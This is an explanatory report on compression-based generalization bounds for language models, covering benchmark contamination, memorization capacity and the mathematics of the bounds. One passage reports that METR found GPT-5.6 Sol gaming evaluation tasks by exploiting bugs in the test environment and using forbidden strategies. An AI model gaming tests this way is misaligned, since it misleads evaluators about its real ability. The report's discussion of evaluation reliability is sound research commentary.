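# Compression-based generalization bounds for large language models: how they work and what they certify

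## Why test scores leave open how well a language model generalizes

A large language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of a passage. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it gives high probability to what actually comes next. The model generalizes if what it learned carries over to text outside that collection. A generalization bound is a mathematically guaranteed limit, holding with a stated probability, on how badly the trained model can do on data it has not seen. Compression-based bounds derive this limit by showing that the model fits its training data and can be written down in a short string of bits.

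Researchers had bounds of this kind for image classifiers some years before they had them for text. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues published the first informative ones for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024). They opened with the question that still motivates the work, which is whether these models merely memorize their training data or learn something that extends beyond it. Test scores, the seemingly obvious way to find out, have become hard to interpret for the most capable models.

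### Loss, risk and the gap between them

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If the logarithm is base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A token given probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, one given probability 1/1,024 has a loss of 10 bits, and one given probability 1 has a loss of zero. The loss has no upper limit because the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Some papers use natural logarithms and report the loss in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and papers on bounds often write "bits per dimension" for what this report calls bits per token.

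In a toy language with eight tokens, guessing uniformly gives each token probability 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits per token. If a small model averages 1 bit per token on its training text, its training risk is 1 bit. If it gives the right token probability 1/4 half of the time and 1/8 the other half on fresh text from the same source, its loss there averages 2.5 bits. That is its population risk, the expected loss on new data from the source. The generalization gap is the difference between the two risks, 1.5 bits.

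A lookup table that stores the training text word for word and guesses blindly everywhere else has a training risk of 0 and a population risk of 3 bits. Training risk alone would rank the table above the model, although the table predicts new text no better than chance.

We can't observe the population risk directly, because it is an average over everything the source might still produce, but we can estimate it on text kept out of training or prove an upper bound on it. In the toy language, blind guessing achieves 3 bits, so a proof that the model's population risk is at most 2.8 bits would show that the model does better than guessing. A proof that it is at most 3.4 bits would be correct but useless. Such a bound is called vacuous.

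Raising 2 to the power of the loss in bits per token gives an effective number of equally likely choices, so reducing the loss by one bit halves that number. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research relies, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of 15.62 bits. Lotfi and colleagues measured 4.35 bits for the smallest GPT-2 on text outside its training set. Two to the power 4.35 is about 20, so the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a random choice among 20 tokens. The model may be nearly certain in the middle of a stock phrase and much less certain at the start of a sentence.

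### Three scores from 2026

Developers usually advertise benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves, rather than loss. In 2026 three prominent scores proved hard to interpret for different reasons, and what a generalization bound could contribute depends on the reason.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* came out on February 23, 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in at least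 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details that were missing from the description, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that were not part of the stated task.

The same audit also found that models had been exposed to some of the tasks during training. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original human fix or specific wording from the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which mention a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem statement left out.

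Faulty tests lower the score by rejecting correct solutions, while prior exposure to the problems raises it. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no honest solution could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A model that scores 80.9% might therefore be close to perfect, or memorization might have raised its score, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

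Moving to a newer benchmark did not solve the problem. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. This time the defects included tests that checked too little to catch incomplete fixes.

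ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% in one run and 99.9% in another. The two runs used different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model, returns its moves and manages what it can carry from one turn to the next. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for the purpose.

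Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard one at maximum effort. Press coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out in correcting the outlet's own launch story. The gap between Astra's scores in the two harnesses is a measurement problem. Memorization can hardly explain it, because the model had whatever it retained from training in both. ARC Prize now reports both scores and uses them for separate purposes, to compare models under identical conditions and to measure what a model can do with its maker's own equipment.

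The remaining case concerns the model's behavior during testing. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, summarizes ability on software tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half of the time. On June 26 it published three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ in how they treat attempts where the model cheated. The model had exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out, and METR detected this more often than for any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them removes all the data for several informative long tasks and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from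 13 to 11,400 (the upper end is more than five years of full-time work).

METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. The evaluators instead relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, but the main uncertainty is about what the model was doing when it passed and whether that deserves credit.

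A generalization bound addresses only one of these difficulties, memorization. It applies to a loss that has already been defined, and limits how far the average loss on fresh data can exceed the average on the training data. If a test rejects correct programs, the bound covers the rate of passing that flawed test. The bound does not establish which of two harnesses is better, and successes achieved by cheating count if the scoring accepts them. Memorization is different because a score on problems that were in the training data is at least partly a training risk reported as a test result, and the bound limits the gap between training risk and population risk.

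### Contamination beyond exact copies

Outsiders can only probe closed models for exposure to test items indirectly, but the training data of Olmo 3 is public. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched that data for semantic duplicates of test items. A semantic duplicate poses the same task as the test item, or a more general version of it, in different words, so that learning to solve the duplicate is enough to solve the test item. The researchers found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a benchmark of competition programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They searched all the data from later training stages but only a 1% sample of the pretraining text, so the 76% is a lower bound.

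The usual filters mostly look for matching strings. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the filtering procedures behind several well-known models, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. Word-for-word copies had got through as well: at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, was sitting in one of the Olmo training sets. (The Olmo team has since fixed this.)

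Researchers split benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on paraphrased duplicates of one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning over short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on the half with duplicates in the training data and by about as much on the other half. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, 4 items in 10,000, accuracy on the items without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, so they call the result shallow generalization. This last finding has the weakest evidence, as they partly concede, because Olmo 3 scores near chance on the comparison benchmark for MuSR, and a real improvement there might not have shown.

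The MuSR result makes it hard to separate memory from generalization cleanly. The model does well on the half of the questions it had not seen, which is fresh data from the same source, and the gap between the halves is close to zero. By the definitions above, this model generalizes. But population risk is always defined for a particular source, so a model can have low population risk on MuSR questions without being much better at reasoning about anything else.

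### How much training text models keep

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposing claims in the copyright suits over AI training. Plaintiffs call the models giant copy machines, while the companies answer that the weights hold only statistical correlations. The paper's measurements support neither claim. The researchers took 200 books and 14 models with published weights, and calculated how likely each model was to continue a 50-token passage with exactly the next 50 tokens of the book. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 1 in 1,000.

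The threshold is stricter than it sounds. Over 50 tokens, it requires an average probability of about 87% per token, or a loss of roughly 0.2 bits. The smallest GPT-2, a far weaker model, averages 4.35 bits per token on text it has not seen. By this standard, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, had memorized a few of them almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also recovered long, nearly verbatim stretches of some books from deployed commercial systems, although most of its experiments recovered 10% of the book or less.

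A language model cannot have memorized all its training text, because it doesn't have room. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They also mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they estimate take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits each, the parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that text. This is a long extrapolation from the random-string experiments, whose models had at most 20 million parameters, but the rate would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion.

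On real text, Morris and colleagues separate generalization from unintended memorization, which is the information a model holds about its particular training set beyond what it has learned about the source in general. Models memorize small training sets. As the set outgrows a model's capacity, unintended memorization of each passage falls and performance on new text improves. When the set was large enough and carefully deduplicated, models completed training passages about as often as new ones. Morris and colleagues conclude that every successful extraction of a training passage at that point comes from generalization, just as a model can answer a sum that was not in its training data.

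The capacity limit is consistent with the Harry Potter result, because a model that can't memorize its whole training collection can still memorize some of the texts in it. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 70 billion parameters could hold more than 100,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, even uncompressed. Repetition probably affects which texts a model memorizes, since famous books appear many times in training data, whereas Morris and colleagues removed repeats from theirs. But Cooper and colleagues write that the reasons are not fully understood. A model could also memorize a public benchmark, since a set of 500 programming problems takes up almost no capacity and people copy and discuss it all over the internet.

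In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models on integer sequences, some generated by short arithmetic expressions and others random. They then stored the trained weights at progressively lower precision. The models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences far faster than the structured ones. This is expected if a rule takes few bits to store and an arbitrary list takes about as many bits as it contains. The result also suggests a way to argue against rote memorization without fresh test data, by compressing the model into a short description and checking whether it still fits a training set far too large for that description to contain.

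### The form of the guarantee

A compression bound uses that argument to show that, with probability at least 95%, the model's population risk is at most *B* bits per token. In the papers' notation, the probability is 1 − δ, so 95% corresponds to a δ of 0.05. Whoever computes the bound picks δ in advance, and a smaller δ gives more certainty but raises *B*.

The 95% refers to the draw of the training data. If someone collected a new training set many times and repeated the whole procedure each time, *B* would be lower than the true risk in at most one case in twenty. The 95% is not the probability that the model's next answer is right. *B* is an upper limit on an average, so the loss on particular tokens or documents may be far higher than *B*, and the true risk may be well below it.

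For a heavily compressed version of the smallest GPT-2, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a *B* of 12.12 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 4,450 equally likely tokens, compared with 50,257 for a blind guess. The guarantee is weak but not vacuous. The same compressed model's measured loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits. Later in 2024, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a token-level bound of 4.28 bits, or about 19 choices, for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2, compared with 14.97 bits for a blind guess. This bound applies to a narrower kind of "fresh data", in which the preceding text stays as it was in the sample and only the next token is redrawn.

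For the original GPT-2, without the heavy compression, the 2024 calculation over whole documents gave a ceiling of 70.76 bits on the loss, while the model's measured loss was 4.35. That ceiling is more than four times the loss from blind guessing. The model's description was too long, for that number of documents, for the proof to establish anything, so the high ceiling is no evidence that the model generalizes badly.

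## How a short description of a model yields a guarantee

The bounds of 12.12 bits for the compressed GPT-2 and 70.76 bits for the original come from the same inequality, which adds a penalty to the model's training risk. The penalty grows with the length of the model's description. The proof starts with a model that was not fitted to the data, for which a guarantee is easy to get. It then extends the guarantee to a model that training selected from an enormous set of candidates because it fits the data.

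### A model chosen before the data

Suppose we fix a model *h* before drawing *m* documents at random from some source. Let R(*h*, *x*) be the model's loss on a document *x*, and let R̂(*h*) be its average loss over the *m* documents. This average is called the training risk when the model is trained on those documents. The population risk, R(*h*), is the model's expected loss on a document drawn from the source.

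The loss has to stay within an interval of known width, Δ. One loss that does is the error rate, the share of a document's tokens that the model's first guess gets wrong. It lies between 0 and 1, so Δ is 1. (The loss in bits has no upper limit and needs an adjustment first. Tokens within a document also depend on one another, which is why the data points here are whole documents.)

Because the documents are independent draws, a sample made up mostly of unusually easy ones is unlikely, and it becomes less likely as m grows. Hoeffding's inequality puts a number on this. The probability that R(h) exceeds R̂(h) by t or more is at most

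exp(−2mt² / Δ²)

We can set this equal to the failure probability δ and solve for t:

t = Δ · √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With 8 million documents and a δ of 0.05, t is about 0.0004. So with 95% probability, the model's error rate on fresh documents is at most 0.04 percentage points above its error rate on the sample. A held-out test relies on the same reasoning.

### A model chosen because it fits

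This argument fails for a trained model. A quiz with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible answer sheets. If the correct answers are random, a sheet filled in beforehand has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score. But someone who prepares all 1,024 sheets and looks at the answers before choosing one will always have a perfect sheet, even if they know nothing about the subject. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the chosen sheet. Similarly, Lotfi and colleagues note in their proof that a trained model's losses on its training documents are not independent, because all of those documents helped determine the model.

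The usual remedy is the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. With N candidate models, we allow each a failure probability of δ/N. The probability that the guarantee fails for any of them is then at most δ, so it holds for all N at once, including the one that training selects. The price is a larger margin:

t = Δ · √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

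The margin depends on N only through its logarithm, so a large N may add little to it. Choosing the best of a million candidates raises the margin in the example from 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points.

The number of candidate neural networks is finite, because a computer stores each real-valued weight in a fixed number of bits. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 2 billion bits, so N is 2 to the power of 2 billion and ln N is about 1.4 billion. The margin comes to 9.3, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1.

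### Unequal shares

Nothing in the union bound requires equal shares. We can give each candidate a weight P(h), subject to two conditions: all the weights together sum to at most 1, and we settle them before seeing the data. These weights are the prior. If we allow model h a failure probability of δ·P(h), the total is still at most δ, and solving for the margin as before gives

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

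With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds simultaneously for every candidate h. The complexity term, after the plus sign, is small for models with a large weight and large for all the others. For the model that training finds, the term therefore depends on that model's weight rather than on the size of the candidate set.

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it expresses a belief about which hypotheses are likely. The bound holds even if that belief is wrong, because the proof uses only the two conditions above. If the weights favor the wrong models, the bound for the trained model will be loose.

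### Turning description lengths into weights

We still need a prior that gives a large weight to models that fit real data. Compression bounds give more weight to models with shorter descriptions, and a fact about codes guarantees that these weights add up to at most 1.

A code assigns each model a string of bits. It is prefix-free if no model's string is the beginning of another's, as with 0, 10, 110 and 111. A reader of such a code can always tell where one string ends. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the chance that the sequence starts with a particular string of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). At most one string of a prefix-free code can match the start of the sequence, so the chances for all the code's strings sum to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. For the four strings above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

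We can therefore give a model h whose string is ℓ bits long the weight P(h) = 2^(−ℓ). The model then contributes ln(1/P(h)) = ℓ ln 2 to the complexity term.

The most permissive code describes a model by the shortest computer program that prints it, in a fixed programming language where every program marks its own end. The length of this program is the model's Kolmogorov complexity, K(h). The prior 2^(−K(h)) goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used it for image classifiers in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), before they turned to language.

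No program can compute K(h) for every h. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. But the second program, perhaps a few thousand bits long, would itself print that string, which is a contradiction.

The bound needs only an upper limit on K(h), the length of the shortest program that outputs the model h, and any real compressor provides one. If a fixed decoder can rebuild the model from a file of C bits, then a program of roughly C bits can produce it, so K(h) is at most roughly C. A poor compressor gives a larger C, which makes the bound weaker but still valid.

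The file needs a small surcharge because an ordinary file does not mark its own end. One way to account for this is to give every file of C bits the weight 2^(−C)/C². There are 2^C possible files of that length, so together they receive 1/C², and summing 1/C² over all lengths from 2 bits upward gives about 0.64, safely below 1. The logarithm of the inverse weight is then

ln(1/P(h)) = C ln 2 + 2 ln C

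Lotfi and colleagues use this expression in their bounds for both images and text. This derivation does not involve Kolmogorov complexity.

### What a bit costs

If the decoder can rebuild a model from C = 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes), then C ln 2 is 69,315, 2 ln C is 23, and ln(1/δ) is 3. For the same 8 million documents, dividing the sum of these terms by 16 million and taking the square root gives 0.066, a penalty of 6.6 percentage points. If the model's first guess is wrong for 70% of the tokens in an average training document, then with 95% probability its error rate on new documents is at most 76.6%.

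Almost all of this penalty comes from the length of the description. Reducing δ from one in twenty to one in a billion would add less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so the choice of 95% confidence in these papers hardly affects the bound.

Because of the square root, a description four times as long doubles the penalty. Going from 100,000 to 400,000 bits adds 6.6 points, so it tightens the bound only if the longer description lowers the training error by more than that. The best trade-off between description length and training error often comes from a model much cruder than the best one available.

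The penalty reaches 100 points when the model's description is about 23 million bits long, or 2.9 bits per document. That is less than a fifth of a bit for each of GPT-2's 124 million weights. Storing each weight in 16 bits gives the same penalty as before, 9.3 (930 points), because this code uses the same number of bits for every setting of the weights.

### What has to be settled in advance

The proof fails if the prior depends on the documents that enter the bound. For example, a decoder that already contained the trained weights could reproduce the model from a couple of bits, so the penalty would be close to zero even if the model were a lookup table that had memorized every document. The decoder and everything it relies on, including the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers and connections), must therefore be fixed before the data are drawn.

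The network's random starting weights can also be part of the decoder. A program generates them from a short number, the seed, so anyone with both can regenerate millions of weights exactly. The description then has to cover only what training changed. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) call such material a helper string in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. It can be arbitrarily long and doesn't count toward the description's length, provided it was fixed before anyone looked at the training samples.

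Developers make choices after seeing results, and the bound still holds if the description includes those choices. Recording a choice among H options listed in advance takes log₂ H bits. For their GPT-2 bounds, Lotfi and colleagues searched over five settings, including the learning rate and the number of values a stored weight could take. Their grid has 576 combinations, so 10 bits are enough to identify the one they used. In the example above, 10 more bits raise the penalty by about 0.0003 percentage points. Choosing the best of a thousand random seeds would raise it by about the same amount.

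An architecture is harder to account for. Researchers usually adopt one because it has already worked on similar data, and sometimes on the same data set, so strictly speaking the choice is not independent of the data. But even if they had picked it from a million alternatives, specifying the choice would add only about 20 bits to the model's description, so this is more a gap in the formal argument than a practical problem.

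The guarantee covers the model exactly as the decoder rebuilds it. Fine-tuning it afterwards produces a different model, which needs its own description and training risk.

### Why the training method drops out

The inequality holds for all candidate models simultaneously, so it applies no matter how a particular model was found. The weights could come from gradient descent, an evolutionary search, or an adversary who knows the training data and wants the bound to fail. Training matters only because someone has to find a model that both fits the data and compresses well.

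Researchers can use the bound to test claims about training methods. Many have suspected that networks generalize because of the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues also trained networks on the full data set at every step, which removes that randomness. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, the best error bound was 11.55% with random batches and 11.20% without. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the figures were 74.68% and 75.3%. They concluded that the randomness may help but isn't needed to explain why networks generalize.

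### Networks that fit random labels

The union bound and the idea of preferring short descriptions are much older than modern neural networks. Interest in applying them to large networks grew after Zhang, Bengio and colleagues published *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the correct labels of the CIFAR-10 images with random ones and trained standard networks on them without changing the training settings. One network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. It scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing achieves, compared with up to 89% when trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

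Much of the theory at the time explained generalization by properties of the architecture, such as how many different labelings it could fit. Any such measure has the same value for the network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels. The second network has a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test error, so a valid bound of this type has to allow for a gap that large in both cases. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the experiment shows that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak to explain why deep networks generalize when they do. It doesn't show that deep networks cannot generalize.

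A compression bound can distinguish the two networks. Recording a random choice among ten labels takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. Long lists of random labels almost never have a much shorter description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than lists. A network that reproduces the list from the images is a description of the list, so describing the network must take about 3.3 bits per image. The number of images then cancels out of the complexity term, leaving √(ln 10 / 2), or about 1.07, so the bound is above 100% however large the data set is. In experiments by Lotfi and colleagues, every bound for networks trained on shuffled labels was 100%.

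### Bounds on randomized networks

The first informative bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples came from Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They used a relative of the inequality above called a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It covers a randomized model, which draws a fresh set of weights from a probability distribution Q every time it makes a prediction. The bound limits the average risk over those draws. In place of ln(1/P(h)), it contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), a measure of how far Q has moved from the prior P. In one standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ and for a loss between 0 and 1,

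average R(h) ≤ average R̂(h) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1) )

If Q puts all its probability on a single model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the result is the earlier bound, except that its small terms are slightly larger.

Randomizing can make the penalty smaller. If a network works equally well with a weight anywhere between 0.30 and 0.34, the bits needed to specify 0.3172 are wasted. Spreading Q over the whole range removes those bits from the penalty. But the guarantee then no longer applies to any one network, and developers normally deploy one network with fixed weights. This is one reason the bounds for language models use the single-model version.

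Dziugaite and Roy grouped the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They trained networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters on 55,000 images, then adjusted Q to minimize the bound. Their prior was centered on the random starting weights. The bounds on the error rate were between 16.1% and 22.3%, while the randomized networks' error on test images was about 3%. The bounds were loose, but well below the 50% expected from random guessing. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was vacuous.

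### Compressing image classifiers

Arora and colleagues made compression explicit by replacing a trained network with a simpler one that gives nearly the same outputs on the training data. They relied on their observation that noise added at one layer of the trained network fades as it passes through later layers. If the simpler network has q parameters with r possible values each, there are r^q candidates, and the penalty grows with √(q ln r / m), as in the union bound with equal shares. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) reports that their bounds were orders of magnitude better than earlier ones but still vacuous. The guarantee also covered only the simplified network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later gave a framework that extends the guarantee to the original network.

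Zhou and colleagues used a more direct method, running existing compression software and counting the bits. They removed most of a network's weights and stored the rest at low precision. Because the network tolerated small changes to its weights, they could also add a little random noise, which reduced the effective size by about another quarter. This gave the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, an error rate of at most 96.5%, where guessing gives 99.9%. They also applied the plain single-model bound to SqueezeNet, a compact network that others had already compressed to about half a megabyte, and got 98.6%. This second result is the closest precursor of the language-model bounds.

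Zhou and colleagues obtained the 96.5% bound with a version of the inequality by Olivier Catoni, which is considerably tighter than the square-root formula when the description is long relative to the data. Their model had an effective size of 350 kilobytes and a training error of 35% on 1.2 million images. With these numbers, the square-root formula would give a bound of about 126%.

Four years later, Lotfi and colleagues improved the compression. They trained a small set of numbers that determined all the network's weights, instead of training a full network and then pruning it. For MNIST, the description shrank from 6.23 kilobytes to 0.38 kilobytes.

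| Upper bound on error rate (%) | MNIST, ten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 90 | 90 | 99.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2018 | 46 | 100 | 96.5 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | 11.6 | 58.2 | 93.5 |

A prior learned from part of the training data can give much lower bounds, as long as the bounds are computed only on the rest. Lotfi and colleagues obtained 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet this way, but they argue that these numbers explain little because nearly all the learning goes into the prior, which the bound doesn't constrain. So little learning remains after that that the calculation amounts to testing a finished network on held-out images.

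*Position* (2025), a critique of generalization measures for deep learning, raises a different objection to the 2022 results. It argues that a bound made tight by accepting a large training error mainly measures how good the compression scheme is, rather than explaining why the original network generalizes. For CIFAR-10, the 1.2-kilobyte description adds about 26 percentage points to the error bound with 50,000 training images. Since the bound is 58.2%, the compressed network must misclassify roughly a third of those images, whereas ordinary networks fit all of them. The guarantee is still valid for the compressed network, but it does not describe the network that people actually use.

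## Adapting the bound to text

The inequality from the last section requires a bounded loss and independent data points, but a language model's loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a passage depend heavily on one another. For their first language-model bounds, Lotfi and colleagues altered the model's predictions slightly to limit the loss and treated whole documents as the data points. Later in 2024, they used individual tokens as the data points instead, which makes the penalty much smaller but also changes what the bound guarantees.

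### Putting a ceiling on the loss

If a model gives a token probability zero and the token then appears, the average loss is infinite, however good the other predictions were. A sample of ordinary text can't rule out that such a token will appear later. Lotfi and colleagues note that the worst loss a particular network can produce grows exponentially with the number of layers, so although it could in principle be calculated and used as an upper limit, it is useless for large models.

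They used prediction smoothing instead, which mixes the model's prediction for each token with a uniform guess over the vocabulary:

p_smoothed(token) = (1 − α) · p_model(token) + α / V

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of the uniform guess. Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α). The loss also can't fall quite to zero, because no token's probability reaches 1. The distance between the ceiling and the floor is

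Δ = log₂( 1 + (1 − α)V / α )

For GPT-2, V is 50,257. With α = 0.1, the ceiling is 18.9 bits, the floor is 0.15 bits and Δ is about 18.8 bits.

The smoothed model keeps at least 90% of the probability that the original model assigned to any token, so its loss on a token is never more than log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, higher. Smoothing lowers the loss on tokens to which the original model assigned less probability than a uniform random guess would. For a token with an original probability of one in a billion, the loss falls from 30 bits to 19.

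The resulting guarantee covers only the smoothed model, since the original could still have an enormous loss on some future token. The smoothed model would generate poor text, because at α = 0.1 it would pick one token in ten at random from the whole vocabulary. Bounds on error rates don't need smoothing, because error rates already lie between 0 and 1. Adding the same amount to every token's probability also wouldn't change the model's top-ranked token.

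A larger α lowers the ceiling but makes the predictions worse. In the earlier example, a 100,000-bit description and 8 million documents gave a square-root factor of 0.066. For a loss in bits, the penalty is this factor times Δ.

| α | Δ (bits) | Penalty (bits) | Largest possible cost of smoothing (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 28.9 | 1.90 | 0.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.01 | 22.2 | 1.46 | 0.01 | 1.48 |
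| 0.05 | 19.9 | 1.31 | 0.07 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 18.8 | 1.24 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 2.03 |

Lotfi and colleagues tried eight values of α between 0.0001 and 0.5 and kept the one that gave the lowest bound. This requires no retraining, because smoothing only changes the finished model's output, and recording the choice takes three bits of the description. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues later replaced the search with a formula in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). If a bound multiplies the worst-case loss by a factor C, a good choice of α is about C/(1 + C). For C = 0.066, this gives about 0.06, which agrees with the table.

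The best α also differs from one token to the next. Extra smoothing raises the loss only slightly when the model is unsure, because its prediction is already fairly close to a uniform guess. Smoothing raises the loss most when the model is nearly certain and usually right, as in the middle of a stock phrase. In their token-level paper, Lotfi and colleagues therefore added a small output layer that computes α for the next token from the preceding text. They trained this layer after the rest of the model, on part of the training data, to minimize the bound rather than the loss. The resulting bounds were noticeably lower than with the best single α.

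### Documents as data points

Tokens from the same document are not independent. Once an unusual surname has appeared in a news story, it will probably appear again, and a model that predicts one paragraph of a legal contract badly will probably predict the next one badly too. A thousand tokens from one article therefore provide less information about written English than one token from each of a thousand articles. If we used the number of tokens as the sample size in Hoeffding's inequality, the bound would be far tighter than the data justify.

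For their first bounds, Lotfi and colleagues counted each document as one data point. The loss on a document is the model's average loss over its tokens. This average lies in the same interval as the individual token losses, so Δ stays the same. The tokens in a document can depend on each other in any way, because only their average loss enters the inequality. For documents longer than the 1,024 tokens GPT-2 can read at once, the researchers moved the model's window forward 100 tokens at a time until they had scored the whole document.

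The document-level risk averages the loss within each document and then across documents, so a 50-token notice counts as much as a 5,000-token essay. This makes it a slightly different quantity from the average loss over all tokens.

The proof still assumes that the documents are independent. Lotfi and colleagues stress that independence depends on the sampling method, not on what the documents contain. If we draw names from a hat and put each one back, the draws are independent even if half the slips say "Smith". For the same reason, near-identical documents in a corpus don't invalidate the bound.

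What the bound guarantees depends on the source of the training documents. Ideally, the source is the process that produces documents of this kind, and the training set is an independent sample from it. This is an idealization, since people who build a corpus from the web tend to collect pages in batches, by site or by link. If we instead draw documents at random from a finished collection, they are independent by construction, but the guarantee then applies only to that collection.

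Lotfi and colleagues make this distinction for a variant of their bound that uses 1,024-token chunks as data points. Several chunks may come from the same long document, so they are not independent draws from the underlying source. The bound is still valid if the chunks are sampled at random from a fixed data set, and it then applies to the other chunks in that set. For the compressed GPT-2, the chunk-level bound was 12.09 bits, almost the same as the document-level bound of 12.12.

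### Estimating the training risk from a sample

The right-hand side of the bound includes the training risk, and measuring that risk exactly requires running the trained model over the whole training set. Lotfi and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public collection of more than 9 billion tokens, for which this would have taken three days on eight GPUs. They instead evaluated the model on 10,000 randomly chosen documents, which took 45 minutes on one GPU.

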